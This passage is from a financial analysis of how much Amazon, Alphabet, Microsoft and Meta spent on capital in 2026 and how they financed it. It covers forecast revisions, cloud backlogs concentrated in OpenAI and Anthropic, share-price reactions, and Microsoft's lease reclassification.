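| 5 | 22.5 | 28 | +5.5 |

Every investment in this example returns twice its cost, but free cash flow gets worse for three years and turns positive only after spending stops growing. If each investment instead brought in only 15% of its cost a year and never paid for itself, free cash flow would be minus $10 billion in the first year and minus $13.5 billion in the second, not much worse than in the profitable case. Jassy is therefore right that falling free cash flow doesn't show the spending is a mistake, though the lag he describes isn't evidence that it will pay off.

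He cites AWS's history as evidence. Its early growth also required heavy capex, which reduced free cash flow, and at a 2014 planning meeting a senior leader asked why Amazon was in the business at all. In 2025, AWS earned $45.6 billion in operating income, more than half of Amazon's total.

The new investments have less time to earn back their cost. In 2025, Amazon cut the useful life of some servers and networking equipment from six years to five because technology was changing faster, particularly in AI. If equipment in the example above lasted only four years, each investment would return 1.6 times its cost instead of 2 times.

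Jassy expects "compelling" operating margins and returns on invested capital but has not given a target for either. AWS's operating income divided by its assets at the end of the period, a rough measure of the return, was 26% in 2024, 18% in 2025 and 16% in the twelve months to March 2026. Some of the decline is consistent with Jassy's account, because the assets include data centers and equipment that aren't yet producing revenue. The ratio should recover as they come into use, but it will take a year or two to see whether it does.

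AWS's depreciation is already growing faster than its sales. It rose 66% from a year earlier, to $7.3 billion, and AWS's operating margin fell from 39.5% to 37.7%. AWS is still very profitable, and its operating income grew 23%.

Amazon could probably spend less if demand disappointed. Its ordinary purchase orders, including those for capital equipment, are generally cancellable at least in part. At the end of March it had $19.1 billion of unconditional purchase obligations due in the rest of 2026. That total includes energy and media content, so the capital spending in it is at most 12% of the $157 billion Amazon still had to spend to reach its forecast. Slowing down would be harder where Amazon has promised capacity to customers, and the largest of those promises, to OpenAI and Anthropic, run well beyond 2026.

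## What the April figures add up to

The four companies spent a combined $130.65 billion on capital spending projects in the first quarter and forecast as much as $725 billion for 2026. The day before, outside estimates had totaled about $670 billion. Microsoft, which had not previously given a forecast, accounted for $40 billion of the $55 billion difference. The other $15 billion came from companies raising their published forecasts.

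### First-quarter spending

None of the companies publishes the combined figure of $130.65 billion. Calculating it requires subtracting sale proceeds and incentives from Amazon's purchases and adding lease principal payments to Meta's.

| First quarter of 2026 | Capex ($ billion) | What the figure includes |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 43.23 | Purchases of $44.20 billion minus $0.97 billion of proceeds and incentives |
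| Alphabet | 35.67 | Purchases |
| Microsoft | 31.9 | Deliveries plus new finance leases |
| Meta | 19.84 | Purchases of $19.00 billion plus $0.84 billion of lease principal |
| Total | 130.65 | |

Leaving out both adjustments gives $130.77 billion, which is close enough to the correct total that the errors would be easy to miss. The second decimal place means little because Microsoft rounds its figure to the nearest $0.1 billion.

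The four companies' capital spending in the first quarter of 2026 was 71% higher than a year earlier, according to Tech Brew's *Big tech's AI spending problem is getting bigger* (2026), which cites the New York Times. The companies' own accounts show the same percentage increase, from about $76.5 billion in the first quarter of 2025.

The first quarter of 2026 was also a narrow record. In the last quarter of 2025, Microsoft spent $37.5 billion, Alphabet $27.9 billion (Alphabet 2026) and Meta $22.1 billion. For Amazon, Fitzgerald adds new finance leases to purchases, which gives $45.8 billion for the first quarter of 2026, 13% more than in the previous quarter. Amazon therefore spent about $40.5 billion in the last quarter of 2025 by that measure, and less without the leases. The four companies' combined spending in that quarter was at most about $128 billion.

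The four companies' combined spending rose by about 4% from the previous quarter if Amazon's is measured Fitzgerald's way in both quarters. Alphabet and Amazon spent more, while Microsoft and Meta spent less. Much of Microsoft's decline came from the timing of leases and deliveries. Using Microsoft's cash payments instead of its capex in both quarters would raise the combined growth to about 10%.

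### The forecasts for the year

The four forecasts add up to between $695 billion and $725 billion. The Irish Times' *Google outpaces rivals as Big Tech's AI spending plans rise to $725bn* compares the higher total with $410 billion in 2025, an increase of 77%. The lower total would be an increase of 70%. Meta's forecast has a range of $20 billion and Alphabet's a range of $10 billion. Amazon and Microsoft gave single figures, which could also prove too low, so total spending could exceed $725 billion.

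Several other totals circulated. One, $650 billion, comes from Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech to Spend $650 Billion This Year as AI Race Intensifies* (February 6, 2026), which added up the companies' first forecasts. Microsoft had not published one, so Bloomberg must have used an estimate. The other three companies' ranges then totaled $490–520 billion, which leaves $130–160 billion for Microsoft.

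The headline of Goldman (2026), *Big Tech will spend nearly $700 billion on AI this year*, fits the low-end total of $695 billion. Goldman also wrote that spending could surpass $700 billion, which is consistent with the higher total. Another Fortune newsletter that day put $665 billion in its headline, close to the estimates from before the results. Gerut (2026) mentioned estimates of more than $600 billion, but only for AI-related capex.

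The $725 billion includes more than AI spending, though many headlines describe all of it that way. Amazon's $200 billion also pays for warehouses, and all three cloud companies buy servers for ordinary computing.

### Where the extra $55 billion came from

Yahoo Finance's *'Magnificent 7' Earnings Rush Reveals AI Spending Surge* (2026) reported that the four companies' combined capital spending forecast for 2026 rose from about $670 billion to $725 billion. Both totals use the top end of each company's range.

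| Billions of dollars | Estimate before the results | Forecast on April 29 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 150 | 190 | +40 |
| Meta | 135 | 145 | +10 |
| Alphabet | 185 | 190 | +5 |
| Amazon | 200 | 200 | 0 |
| Total | 670 | 725 | +55 |

The $150 billion figure for Microsoft, which is its latest quarter's capital spending multiplied by four, was slightly below analysts' average estimates of $152–155 billion. If those estimates are used instead, the total increase falls to $50–53 billion, and Microsoft still accounts for at least 70% of it.

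Bloomberg's *US Big Tech ratchets up AI spending to $725b this year* (2026) correctly called Microsoft's $190 billion its first estimate, while Tech Brew wrote that Microsoft had raised its projection. In January, Microsoft may already have had a plan to spend nearly that much, which it disclosed only in April. The $55 billion therefore measures how much outsiders' expectations changed, and the companies' budgets may have changed less.

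### Prices, an acquisition and added capacity

The table divides the increase roughly, using the companies' explanations. It assumes that the earlier estimate of $150 billion included none of Microsoft's $25 billion in higher component costs.

| Billions of dollars | Microsoft | Meta | Alphabet | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher component prices | 25 | 5–10 | – | 30–35 |
| Acquisition of Intersect | – | – | 5 | 5 |
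| Added capacity and other causes | 15 | 0–5 | – | 15–20 |

On this assumption, higher prices account for 55–64% of the increase. The share could be lower, because Hood did not say which earlier prices she was comparing with. Memory was already getting more expensive in late 2025, so some of the $25 billion may already have been in the spending that outsiders multiplied by four.

It is also unclear how much of the last row is new capacity. Microsoft's $15 billion includes finance leases and any error in the outside estimate. For Meta, The Irish Times mentions competition for land, power and skilled workers, so some of the extra data center spending may go to higher prices too. The $5 billion for Intersect will build power plants and data centers, but Intersect might have built some of them without Alphabet.

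Amazon and Alphabet did not attribute any of their forecasts to higher component prices, but they were buying in the same market. If higher prices accounted for 13% of all four budgets, as they did for Microsoft's, they would make up about $95 billion of the $725 billion. Without them, spending would be rising by 54% instead of 77%. The true effect is probably smaller, since a good part of Amazon's budget is unrelated to data centers and Amazon arranged some of its memory supply early. Even so, capacity is clearly growing more slowly than spending. Fitzgerald noted that the main complaint on the earnings calls had shifted from a lack of capacity to the cost of components.

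Even complete accounts from the companies would not fully separate the effect of higher prices from the effect of buying more hardware. Cloud companies' orders were a main cause of the memory shortage, so each company's plan to add capacity raised hardware prices for everyone.

### What the forecasts required

To meet their forecasts, the four companies together had to spend an average of $188–198 billion in each of the three remaining quarters.

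| Billions of dollars | Forecast for 2026 | Average needed per remaining quarter | Increase on the first quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | about 200 | 52 | 21% |
| Alphabet | 180–190 | 48–51 | 35–44% |
| Microsoft | about 190 | 53 | 65% |
| Meta | 125–145 | 35–42 | 77–110% |
| Total | 695–725 | 188–198 | 44–52% |

If spending rose by the same percentage every quarter, it would have to grow by 19–22% each time, much faster than the few percent the companies had just reported. It would reach about $222–239 billion in the last quarter, an annual rate of roughly $900 billion or more going into 2027.

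The forecasts look less steep, however, when compared with spending in 2025. To meet them, the companies had to spend 69–78% more in the last three quarters of 2026 than the roughly $333 billion they spent in the same months of 2025. Their first-quarter spending had just grown 71% from a year earlier. The first quarter made up about 19% of the year's spending in 2025, and would make up 18–19% in 2026 if the forecasts were right. The forecasts therefore implied that spending would keep growing at about the same yearly rate, with an increase during the year similar to that in 2025.

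### How share prices moved

Investors reacted very differently to the four reports.

| | Change in expected 2026 capex | After hours on April 29 | April 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | +$5 billion | up 7% | closed up more than 9%, at a record |
| Amazon | none | down nearly 2%, then up 3% | down about 1% in the morning |
| Microsoft | +$35–40 billion | roughly flat | down about 3% in the morning |
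| Meta | +$10 billion | down 6–7% | down about 10% in the morning |

The morning figures come from Tech Brew, and Alphabet's closing gain comes from Fortune (2026). D'Innocenzio's article on the morning of April 30 had a headline about Amazon's stock falling on "AI capex fears", but Goldman listed Amazon among the gainers that afternoon.

The size of the capital spending surprise does not explain these share price moves. Microsoft's was by far the largest, but its shares fell much less than Meta's. Alphabet also announced a significant increase for 2027, but its shares rose the most. Meta's after-hours fall put it on course to lose $113 billion of market value, according to The Irish Times, more than eleven times the amount it had added to its forecast.

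Dec Mullarkey of SLC Management told the Financial Times that investors feared Meta's "once capital-light money machine" was becoming "a capital-intensive incinerator". Meta's forecast equaled 56–64% of its annualized first-quarter revenue, compared with 57% for Microsoft, 41–43% for Alphabet and 28% for Amazon. Because Microsoft's percentage was within Meta's range, capital intensity alone cannot explain why Meta's shares fell so much further than Microsoft's.

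Bloomberg pointed out that the other three companies, unlike Meta, run cloud services and could rent out excess capacity. The Irish Times also mentioned a drop in users and Zuckerberg's vague timeline for better AI models. Meta attributed the drop to internet disruptions in Iran and restrictions on WhatsApp in Russia, so it is weak evidence about Meta's AI plans. Matt Britzman of Hargreaves Lansdown thought the reaction was unfair and described the market as treating "spending more" as "an automatic negative" (Jackson, 2026, *Alphabet leads Mag 7 earnings as AI revenues accelerate across Big Tech*).

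The explanations for the cloud companies' share price moves mostly concerned growth relative to expectations. Google Cloud far exceeded analysts' forecasts. AWS grew by 28%, but Britzman said investors had hoped for closer to 30%. Azure grew slightly faster than forecast, but SiliconANGLE attributed investors' weak response to light guidance and the higher capex. Microsoft's shares had also risen by 18% in the previous month, so the price probably already reflected some of the good news.

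This explanation fits the order of the moves better than capex does. It fits Meta only with Bloomberg's point added, since Meta's revenue grew by 33%, the fastest of the four. Investors seem to have accepted higher spending most readily where outside customers were visibly paying for the capacity.

### The case from cloud revenue

Brent Thill, an analyst at Jefferies, told the Financial Times that recent revenue growth showed the companies could afford the spending, and that "the bear thesis is garbage". Stephen Ju of UBS thought Alphabet's results would give investors more confidence about the return on investment.

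The cloud businesses grew quickly. Quarterly revenue rose from a year earlier by $8.3 billion at AWS, $7.9 billion in Microsoft's Intelligent Cloud segment, which includes Azure, and $7.8 billion at Google Cloud. Google Cloud's percentage growth was much faster because it started from a smaller base. The combined increase was $24 billion a quarter, or about $96 billion a year, compared with the roughly $338 billion the three companies spent on capex in 2025.

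The profit figures are less encouraging. Operating income in the three businesses rose by almost $10 billion from a year earlier, or about $39 billion at an annual rate, which is roughly 12% of 2025 capex. The comparison is imprecise because some of that capex went to other businesses or to data centers that had not yet opened, and most of the depreciation was still to come.

Google Cloud is the smallest of the three but produced nearly half of the increase in operating income, which is another good reason for the rise in Alphabet's shares.

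On Microsoft's call, Thill asked Hood why investors thought AI would be so expensive when Microsoft, Google and Amazon were all reporting higher margins. Company-wide operating margins had risen at all three, but results were mixed in the cloud businesses, where most of the new equipment goes. Google Cloud's margin rose sharply, AWS's fell, and Intelligent Cloud's operating income grew more slowly than its revenue.

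Net income was less reliable evidence because gains on shareholdings had raised it at Amazon as well as Alphabet. Amazon's net income of $30.3 billion included a pre-tax gain of $16.8 billion on its investments in Anthropic. Such gains reflect what investors will pay for AI companies rather than what data centers earn.

### How much of the backlog depends on OpenAI and Anthropic

The backlogs were the companies' best evidence that demand would last beyond 2026. At the end of March, the three cloud companies had $1,453 billion of contracted revenue they had not yet earned, much of it from two customers. That was about two and a half times their combined capex forecasts for the year.

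| Backlog at the end of March | Total ($ billion) | Known large AI contracts ($ billion) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 627 | OpenAI, about 280 | about 45% |
| Google Cloud | 462 | Anthropic, about 200 | about 43% |
| AWS | 364 | OpenAI, up to 138 | up to 38% |
| Total | 1,453 | about 620 | about 43% |

The Microsoft row uses the share that Microsoft gave in January, and the AWS row assumes that Amazon had yet to deliver most of what OpenAI had committed to buy. The table leaves out Anthropic's contracts with Microsoft and Amazon, so OpenAI and Anthropic's combined share of the backlog was probably higher than shown. Without the contracts in the table, the backlog would cover about 1.4 years of capital spending at the forecast rate.

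The figure for Google is the least certain. Reuters' *Anthropic commits to spending $200 billion on Google's cloud and chips* (2026) took it from the news site The Information, which relied on a person with knowledge of the deal. Google and Anthropic did not disclose an amount when they announced the partnership in April, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic commits $200 billion to Google Cloud over five years*. The backlog figure is for March 31, so the 43% is right only if the two companies had signed the contract by then.

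Google Cloud's backlog grew by about $222 billion during the quarter, which makes an earlier signing likely. In that case, Anthropic could account for up to 90% of the growth. Alphabet attributed the increase to "strong demand for our enterprise AI offerings" and the inclusion of TPU sales. That can still be true, but if most of the growth came from one contract, the doubled backlog is much weaker evidence of broad demand than it first seemed.

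Anthropic and OpenAI account for around half of the $2 trillion backlog at Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle, according to The Information, as quoted by Parekh in *Anthropic & OpemAI > half of $2 trillion in Cloud Co backlogs*. Oracle, a smaller cloud provider that is not one of the four companies in this report, had a backlog of $553 billion, according to Cloud Wars.

#### Current revenue

Ed Zitron, a critic of the AI industry, argues that current AI revenue is just as concentrated. beSpacific's *Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Meta to spend $1 trillion in 2027 on AI* (2026) quotes his estimates that OpenAI provides at least 71% of Microsoft's AI revenue and Anthropic 80% of Amazon's. The companies have not published these shares.

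The estimate for Microsoft is plausible. The leading AI developers provided just over a tenth of its cloud revenue in the year to June. The same share of first-quarter cloud revenue, annualized, would be about $22 billion, or 60% of Microsoft's $37 billion AI business. Microsoft can therefore have a broad cloud business and still depend on a few customers for most of its AI sales.

Zitron's comparison of revenue with capex is much less sound. Zitron puts Amazon's AI revenue at 0.419% of the $298 billion it has spent on AI, but this divides one month's revenue by several years' spending. At an annual rate of $15 billion, revenue would be 5% of that spending. The $298 billion is also more than all of Amazon's capex since the start of 2024, including warehouses. Even so, $15 billion a year is small next to a budget of $200 billion.

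#### How serious the risk is

Evans (2026), in *Hyperscaler Backlog Soars to $2.33 Trillion*, dismissed the worry in August, arguing that each cloud company had a broad and diverse set of customers, but accepted that, in theory, OpenAI or Anthropic could fail. Having many customers is reassuring for existing cloud services, but it does not change the share of the contracted money that comes from two companies. Google Cloud's backlog continued to grow, reaching $561 billion in the third quarter, according to AlphaSense's *Alphabet Inc Earnings* (2026).

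A better counterargument is that other customers could use the equipment. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the leading AI developers, including the labs inside Google and Meta, probably use less than half of the world's AI compute. While cloud companies were turning customers away, they could probably have found new customers for capacity one developer gave up, though perhaps at lower prices.

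Replacing a failed AI developer as a customer would be harder if it had failed because overall demand for AI had weakened. Epoch AI expects the top labs' share of compute to grow, possibly by a lot within a few years. The cloud companies were building much of their new capacity for these labs, so replacing one would become more difficult as the contracts took effect. Anthropic's deal with Google and OpenAI's use of Amazon's Trainium chips both start only in 2027, but much of the spending to serve them had to come earlier.

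## May to July 2026: new financing and new forecasts

In April, Alphabet and Amazon planned to spend more cash than their operations were bringing in, so outside financing became more important. Alphabet bought back none of its shares in the first quarter, and in June it began selling new ones. In late July all four companies changed their capital spending forecasts, and the combined total rose to $720–745 billion.

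### Alphabet's share sale

On June 1, Alphabet (2026) announced that it would raise $80 billion by selling shares, which Bloomberg's *Alphabet to Raise $80 Billion in Equity for AI Spending* (2026) called one of the largest equity deals ever. Investors asked for more shares than Alphabet was offering, according to Google's *Alphabet investor presentation* (2026). A day later, Alphabet (2026) set the prices and increased the total to $84.75 billion. The banks managing the sale then used their options to buy more shares, which brought the total to $90 billion, according to *Alphabet in Upsized $90 Billion Equity Offerings* by Cleary Gottlieb, Alphabet's law firm.

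| Billions of dollars | Plan on June 1 | Pricing on June 2 | After the banks' options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary shares sold to the public | 15 | 18 | 20.7 |
| Convertible preferred stock | 15 | 16.75 | 19.3 |
| Shares sold to Berkshire Hathaway | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Gradual sales from the third quarter (maximum) | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Total | 80 | 84.75 | 90 |

Even the full $90 billion was only about 2% of Alphabet's market value at the offering price. Berkshire Hathaway, the conglomerate Warren Buffett built, had been buying Alphabet shares since the third quarter of 2025. It paid about 1% less per share than the public did.

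The preferred stock pays a dividend of 6.25% a year, or about $1.2 billion in total, and converts into ordinary shares in May 2029. The number of shares depends on the share price at the time. For each $1,000 of the Class A series, investors will get 2.816 shares if the price is about $355 or less, 2.252 shares if it is about $444 or more, and $1,000 worth of shares if it is in between. The shares would be worth $845 at a price of $300, and $1,126 at $500. Alphabet will issue 20% fewer shares if the price is $444 than if it is $355, but it has to pay the dividend until the conversion.

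Alphabet planned to use the $40 billion of gradual sales to replace cash it spends on employees' taxes. When employees receive shares as pay, Alphabet withholds some of the shares and pays the taxes in cash, which it expected to cost about $30 billion in 2026. Alphabet described the sales as an administrative change, and only the other $50 billion was directly for general purposes such as capex. But the gradual sales still help pay for data centers, because they leave Alphabet with cash that would otherwise have gone to taxes.

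Alphabet explained the sale by saying that customers wanted more AI services than it could supply, and that it wanted to pay for the extra capacity "in a balanced way while retaining a healthy balance sheet". It had already borrowed over $85 billion in a year, including about $20 billion since the end of March.

On the July earnings call, Doug Anmuth of JPMorgan asked Ashkenazi how she weighed debt against equity. She said Alphabet first looks at how much it can fund from operations, and then at debt (AllMind, 2026). Its debt had grown from about $16 billion to about $100 billion in a year, and she said selling shares kept the balance sheet strong. Alphabet had no plans to sell more shares beyond the gradual sales.

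Much of the money from the share sales was probably for 2027, when Alphabet expected capex to increase significantly again. Alphabet's operations generated $185.7 billion in the twelve months to June, $9–19 billion less than its July capex forecast for 2026. The share sales raised several times that gap, $49.6 billion in the second quarter, according to Quartr's *Alphabet (GOOG) Q2 2026 earnings summary* (2026). Some of the money may have made up for the $33.6 billion that Alphabet spent on acquisitions in the first quarter.

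### How the other companies raised money

Meta issued $24.9 billion of long-term debt in the second quarter and bought back no shares, after buying back more than $10 billion a year earlier, Fortune (2026) reported. Its free cash flow had fallen to $0.8 billion. At the end of June, Meta had $83.7 billion of debt, close to the $90.3 billion it held in cash and marketable securities. Li had warned in January that Meta might eventually owe more than it held.

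Li told Eric Sheridan of Goldman Sachs that Meta had been moving toward "a greater mix of debt" to lower its cost of capital, according to Meta (2026). She thought it prudent to finance long-lived projects, such as AI data centers, with long-term funding. On Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Follow Up Call* (2026), Youssef Squali of Truist asked whether the company might also sell shares. Li said it had no plans to announce and would consider all its options for 2027.

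Meta also brought in partners to pay most of the cost of two data centers. On July 28 it announced a venture with the investment firm BlackRock to develop the 1-gigawatt site in El Paso, Texas. It already had a similar arrangement with the investment firm Blue Owl for Hyperion, a data center in Louisiana. Meta owns 20% of the two projects and has committed to invest 20% of their expected cost of $41 billion, according to Fitzgerald. That leaves about $33 billion to its partners.

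Meta will pay rent on the Texas site from 2028 and the Louisiana site from 2029. Li said the deals let Meta reconsider every four years how much compute it needs. In return, Meta guarantees part of the investment, though the guarantee shrinks over time. The arrangement delays most of the cost and keeps the partners' share out of Meta's capex. If the leases are operating leases, the rent will not count as capex either.

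Amazon had done most of its borrowing in the first quarter. Its long-term debt rose by only $9.8 billion in the second quarter, to $128.9 billion, according to Rivkin's *Amazon.com (AMZN:NASDAQ)*. Fortune (2026) reported that its free cash flow for the twelve months to June was minus $7.6 billion.

Microsoft could still pay for its equipment from its operations, which generated $55.4 billion in the second quarter. After paying $35.8 billion in cash for property and equipment, it had enough left to return $10.2 billion to shareholders. But it also began $5.6 billion of finance leases, which are a form of borrowing. Hood expected interest costs, including those on data center leases, to exceed Microsoft's interest income in the following quarter.

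### The July forecasts

| Capex in 2026, in billions of dollars | April forecast | July forecast | Date | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 180–190 | 195–205 | July 22 | Faster delivery of capacity |
| Meta | 125–145 | 130–145 | July 29 | Less of the year left to predict |
| Microsoft | about 190 | about 175 | July 29 | Change in lease classification |
| Amazon | about 200 | about 220 | July 30 | Higher memory costs |

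#### Alphabet

Ashkenazi said Alphabet's range had risen "primarily due to an acceleration in the delivery of capacity to meet growing demand". She had said in March that earlier chip deliveries can bring spending forward, so some of the extra $15 billion may be money that Alphabet would otherwise have spent in 2027. The company still expected spending to increase significantly that year.

Alphabet also planned to rent more capacity from other companies in the third quarter, which would lower Google Cloud's margin. Pichai said a six-month rental could be worth its very high cost if it let Google keep a large customer for several years. The capex forecast excludes this rent, so it understates Alphabet's spending on new capacity.

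Investors were unimpressed. Alphabet's shares fell by more than 2% in late trading even though revenue had beaten expectations, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

#### Amazon

Jassy attributed Amazon's $20 billion increase to the cost of memory, according to a transcript of the call, Statementdog's *亞馬遜 (AMZN) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026). AWS would have needed an increase of about that size if prices had affected it as much as they affected Microsoft, so Amazon's unchanged April forecast now looks less puzzling. Amazon had probably not fixed the price of all the memory it arranged early.

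If higher prices accounted for the whole increase, Amazon was planning to add no more capacity than before. Jassy said Amazon would still not have enough capacity to meet demand in 2026, and he expected the same in 2027.

He argued that the higher spending would still pay off. Amazon usually buys servers a few months before using them, and they earn back their cost in a little under three years on average. Most customers were signing AI contracts for at least five years. If higher memory prices made a server 15% more expensive and its revenue stayed the same, a payback period of 2.9 years would become about 3.3 years. That is still well within the server's useful life of five or six years, but leaves less time to make a profit. Amazon expected to pass on some of the cost by charging more in new contracts.

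#### Meta

Meta raised only the bottom of its range, so the midpoint rose by $2.5 billion. Mark Mahaney of Evercore asked whether higher costs or faster construction had caused the increase. Li said Meta could see three months further ahead and had less of the year left to predict, but named neither cause.

Li again declined to give a capex figure for 2027. She said Meta was trying to get as much capacity as possible in 2026 and 2027 because it was confident it could use it. For 2028 and later, Meta would prepare buildings and networks but wait to decide on servers until it knew more about demand.

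#### Whether the companies could slow down

Hood and Jassy also described servers as the easiest part of the budget to delay. When Mark Moerdler of Bernstein asked how Microsoft would protect itself if the industry built too much, Hood answered that processors, the company's largest cost, have fairly short lead times, so Microsoft could slow its purchases if demand changed. Jassy said Amazon would not buy servers without demand for them.

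The memory shortage had weakened this safeguard. A company with a take-or-pay supply agreement like Micron's can still buy fewer processors, but it may have to pay for memory it no longer needs.

### Microsoft's change of useful lives

Hood announced that from July 1, the start of fiscal 2027, Microsoft would assume a useful life of 25 years instead of 15 for its data centers and office buildings. She said this reflected how long Microsoft had used its buildings and expected to use them. As a result, more of its future data center leases would be operating leases, which don't count as capex. The change lowered the 2026 forecast from about $190 billion to about $175 billion. Microsoft's investment plans were otherwise unchanged.

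The new figure is not unusual. It is within the range that Alphabet uses and shorter than the life that Amazon expects.

#### The lease test

Under the US accounting standard for leases, ASC 842, a lease is a finance lease if it meets any one of five conditions:

- The tenant becomes the owner at the end.
- The tenant has an option to buy the asset and is reasonably certain to use it.
- The lease covers the major part of the asset's remaining economic life.
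- The payments are together worth substantially all of the asset's value today.
- The asset is so specialized that the owner would have no other use for it afterward.

A lease that meets none of these is an operating lease. Companies commonly treat 75% or more as "the major part" and 90% or more as "substantially all".

Microsoft's change affects the third condition. A 15-year lease on a new data center covers 100% of a 15-year life, so it is a finance lease. The same lease covers only 60% of a 25-year life, so it no longer meets the condition.

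| Lease on a new building | Share of a 15-year life | Share of a 25-year life | Effect of the change under the 75% rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 67% | 40% | None: does not meet the condition either way |
| 15 years | 100% | 60% | No longer meets the condition |
| 20 years | over 100% | 80% | None: meets the condition either way |

The dividing line for a new building is 75% of its life, so the longer life moves it from 11.25 years to 18.75 years. Only leases between those lengths can change category.

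They must also fail the other four conditions, including the one about the value of the payments, which doesn't depend on the building's assumed life. Suppose the data center is worth $10 billion, and its owner expects it to be worth $4 billion when the lease ends. At an interest rate of 4%, that $4 billion is worth about $2.2 billion today:

4 ÷ 1.04¹⁵ ≈ 2.2

The owner therefore needs rent worth about $7.8 billion today to recover the rest. This is 78% of the building's value, below the 90% threshold, so the lease can become an operating lease. If the owner expected the building to be worth nothing after 15 years, the rent would have to cover the full $10 billion, and the lease would remain a finance lease however long Microsoft expected the building to last.

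#### The effect on Microsoft's figures

Under the new assumption, Microsoft records no capex for this lease, instead of the $7.8 billion it would have recorded under the old one when the lease began. The building and the rent of about $0.70 billion a year are unchanged.

Microsoft's free cash flow will look slightly worse, because this lease now reduces it by the full $0.70 billion of rent in the first year instead of about $0.31 billion of interest.

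The longer life also spreads the cost of buildings that Microsoft owns over more years, so annual depreciation on a new $10 billion building falls from $0.67 billion to $0.40 billion. Hood expected only a minimal benefit to operating income in fiscal 2027. The change doesn't apply to servers and other short-lived equipment.

The $15 billion reduction exceeds the $10.3 billion of finance leases that Microsoft began in the first half of 2026, and the change could affect only leases starting in the second half. Microsoft must therefore have planned to start many more data center leases between July and December. Its lower forecast does not show that growth, so outsiders now also have to look at its operating leases to see how much capacity it is adding.

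The change makes Microsoft's capex easier to compare with Amazon's and Alphabet's, which exclude all leases, but it makes the July forecast harder to compare with Microsoft's earlier figures.

### The July total compared with April's

The July forecasts total $720–745 billion, the figure Fitzgerald also gives, which is $20–25 billion more than April's $695–725 billion. Microsoft removed $15 billion from its forecast by reclassifying leases. Adding that back to match April's basis gives a July total of $735–760 billion, an increase of $35–40 billion, or 5–6%.

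| Billions of dollars | April | July, as published | July, on April's basis | Like-for-like change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 | 220 | +20 |
| Alphabet | 180–190 | 195–205 | 195–205 | +15 |
| Meta | 125–145 | 130–145 | 130–145 | 0 to +5 |
| Microsoft | 190 | 175 | 190 | 0 |
| Total | 695–725 | 720–745 | 735–760 | +35 to +40 |

At least half of the increase was for more expensive memory, as was probably also true in April. Only Alphabet, which accounted for $15 billion of the increase, said it was getting more capacity in 2026 than it had expected. Measured on the same basis as in April, the top of the July range is 85% above the $410 billion that the companies spent in 2025, or 82% above it using the published figure.

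The four companies spent about $171 billion in the second quarter, 31% more than in the first. Amazon bought $54.2 billion of property and equipment, before subtracting sale proceeds and incentives. Alphabet's capex was $44.9 billion, Microsoft's $41 billion and Meta's $31.1 billion. To reach the published July forecasts, they would have to average $209–222 billion a quarter in the second half of the year, 22–29% more than in the second quarter.

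## October to December 2026: spending against the forecasts

The four companies spent just over $210 billion in the third quarter, 22% more than in the second and 84% more than a year earlier, according to Fitzgerald. That brought the total for the year to more than $515 billion, already above the $410 billion they spent in all of 2025.

Meta reported its results on October 21, Alphabet and Microsoft on October 28, and Amazon on October 29. Alphabet and Amazon kept their July forecasts. Meta raised the bottom of its range by $5 billion, and Microsoft cut its forecast by $5 billion because outside suppliers had delivered capacity late. The four forecasts then totaled $720–740 billion. EconoTimes' *Four Tech Giants Forecast Up to $740 Billion in 2026 Capital Spending* (2026) gives the same range.

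| Billions of dollars | April forecast | October forecast | Third quarter | January–September | Still needed in the fourth quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | about 200 | about 220 | 78.7 (with finance leases) | about 179 (with finance leases) | at least 41 |
| Alphabet | 180–190 | 195–205 | 51.4 | 132.0 | 63–73 |
| Microsoft | about 190 | about 170 | 45.2 | 118.1 | about 52 |
| Meta | 125–145 | 135–145 | 34.9 | 85.8 | 49–59 |
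| Total | 695–725 | 720–740 | about 210 | about 515 | at least 205–225 |

The table uses Fitzgerald's figure for Amazon's spending, which includes finance leases. Amazon's forecast excludes them, so the company had more than $41 billion left to spend.

Even so, Amazon would have to slow its spending sharply to finish the year at $220 billion. Its free cash flow in the third quarter was about $35 billion lower than a year earlier, and its capex on Fitzgerald's measure was about $43 billion higher. Unless Amazon's operations brought in less cash than in 2025, at least $35 billion of the capex increase was in cash payments, which count toward the forecast.

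Some of Amazon's third-quarter payments were probably for equipment that had arrived earlier. Fitzgerald puts AWS's capex at $51.1 billion, over 73% of the company's total, which implies a total of about $70 billion. That is less than the $78.7 billion, but the figures are consistent if the $70 billion counts equipment on arrival and the $78.7 billion counts payments. Amazon's unpaid equipment bills grew by $9.9 billion in the first quarter. If it was paying those bills in the third quarter, its payments could fall in the fourth without any slowdown in building. Otherwise the $220 billion forecast may prove too low, as the $200 billion forecast did.

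### Which April forecasts proved low

In April, Amazon and Alphabet both underestimated their 2026 spending. Amazon's October forecast was 10% higher than its April one, and the bottom of Alphabet's new range was above the top of its April range. Amazon's explanation in July was that it was paying more for memory, while Alphabet's was that it was receiving capacity sooner than planned.

Meta's April range held up better. Its October range is exactly the upper half of the April one.

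Microsoft's forecast fell by $20 billion, but $15 billion of that came from the July change in how it classifies leases. With the $15 billion added back, the October forecasts total $735–755 billion. If the companies meet them, April's combined forecast will have been about 4–6% too low.

To meet their April forecasts, the four companies needed to spend an average of $188–198 billion a quarter from April to December. They averaged about $191 billion in the second and third quarters, including Amazon's finance leases.

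Meta and Alphabet would need the largest fourth-quarter increases to meet their forecasts. Meta would have to spend 41–69% more than in the third quarter, and Alphabet 23–42% more. Alphabet's third-quarter capex was below the $55.1 billion analysts expected, according to 凤凰网's *自由现金流首次转负，科技巨头AI投资引发担忧* (2026). Large chip deliveries can produce such a jump, but a delay of a few weeks could move billions of dollars of spending into 2027.

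### Microsoft's second half

Microsoft spent $72.9 billion from January to June. Its April forecast left about $117 billion for July to December, 62% more than it spent in the second half of 2025. The October forecast kept most of that increase, leaving about $97 billion, which is 34% more than in the second half of 2025, or 55% more with the reclassified leases added back.

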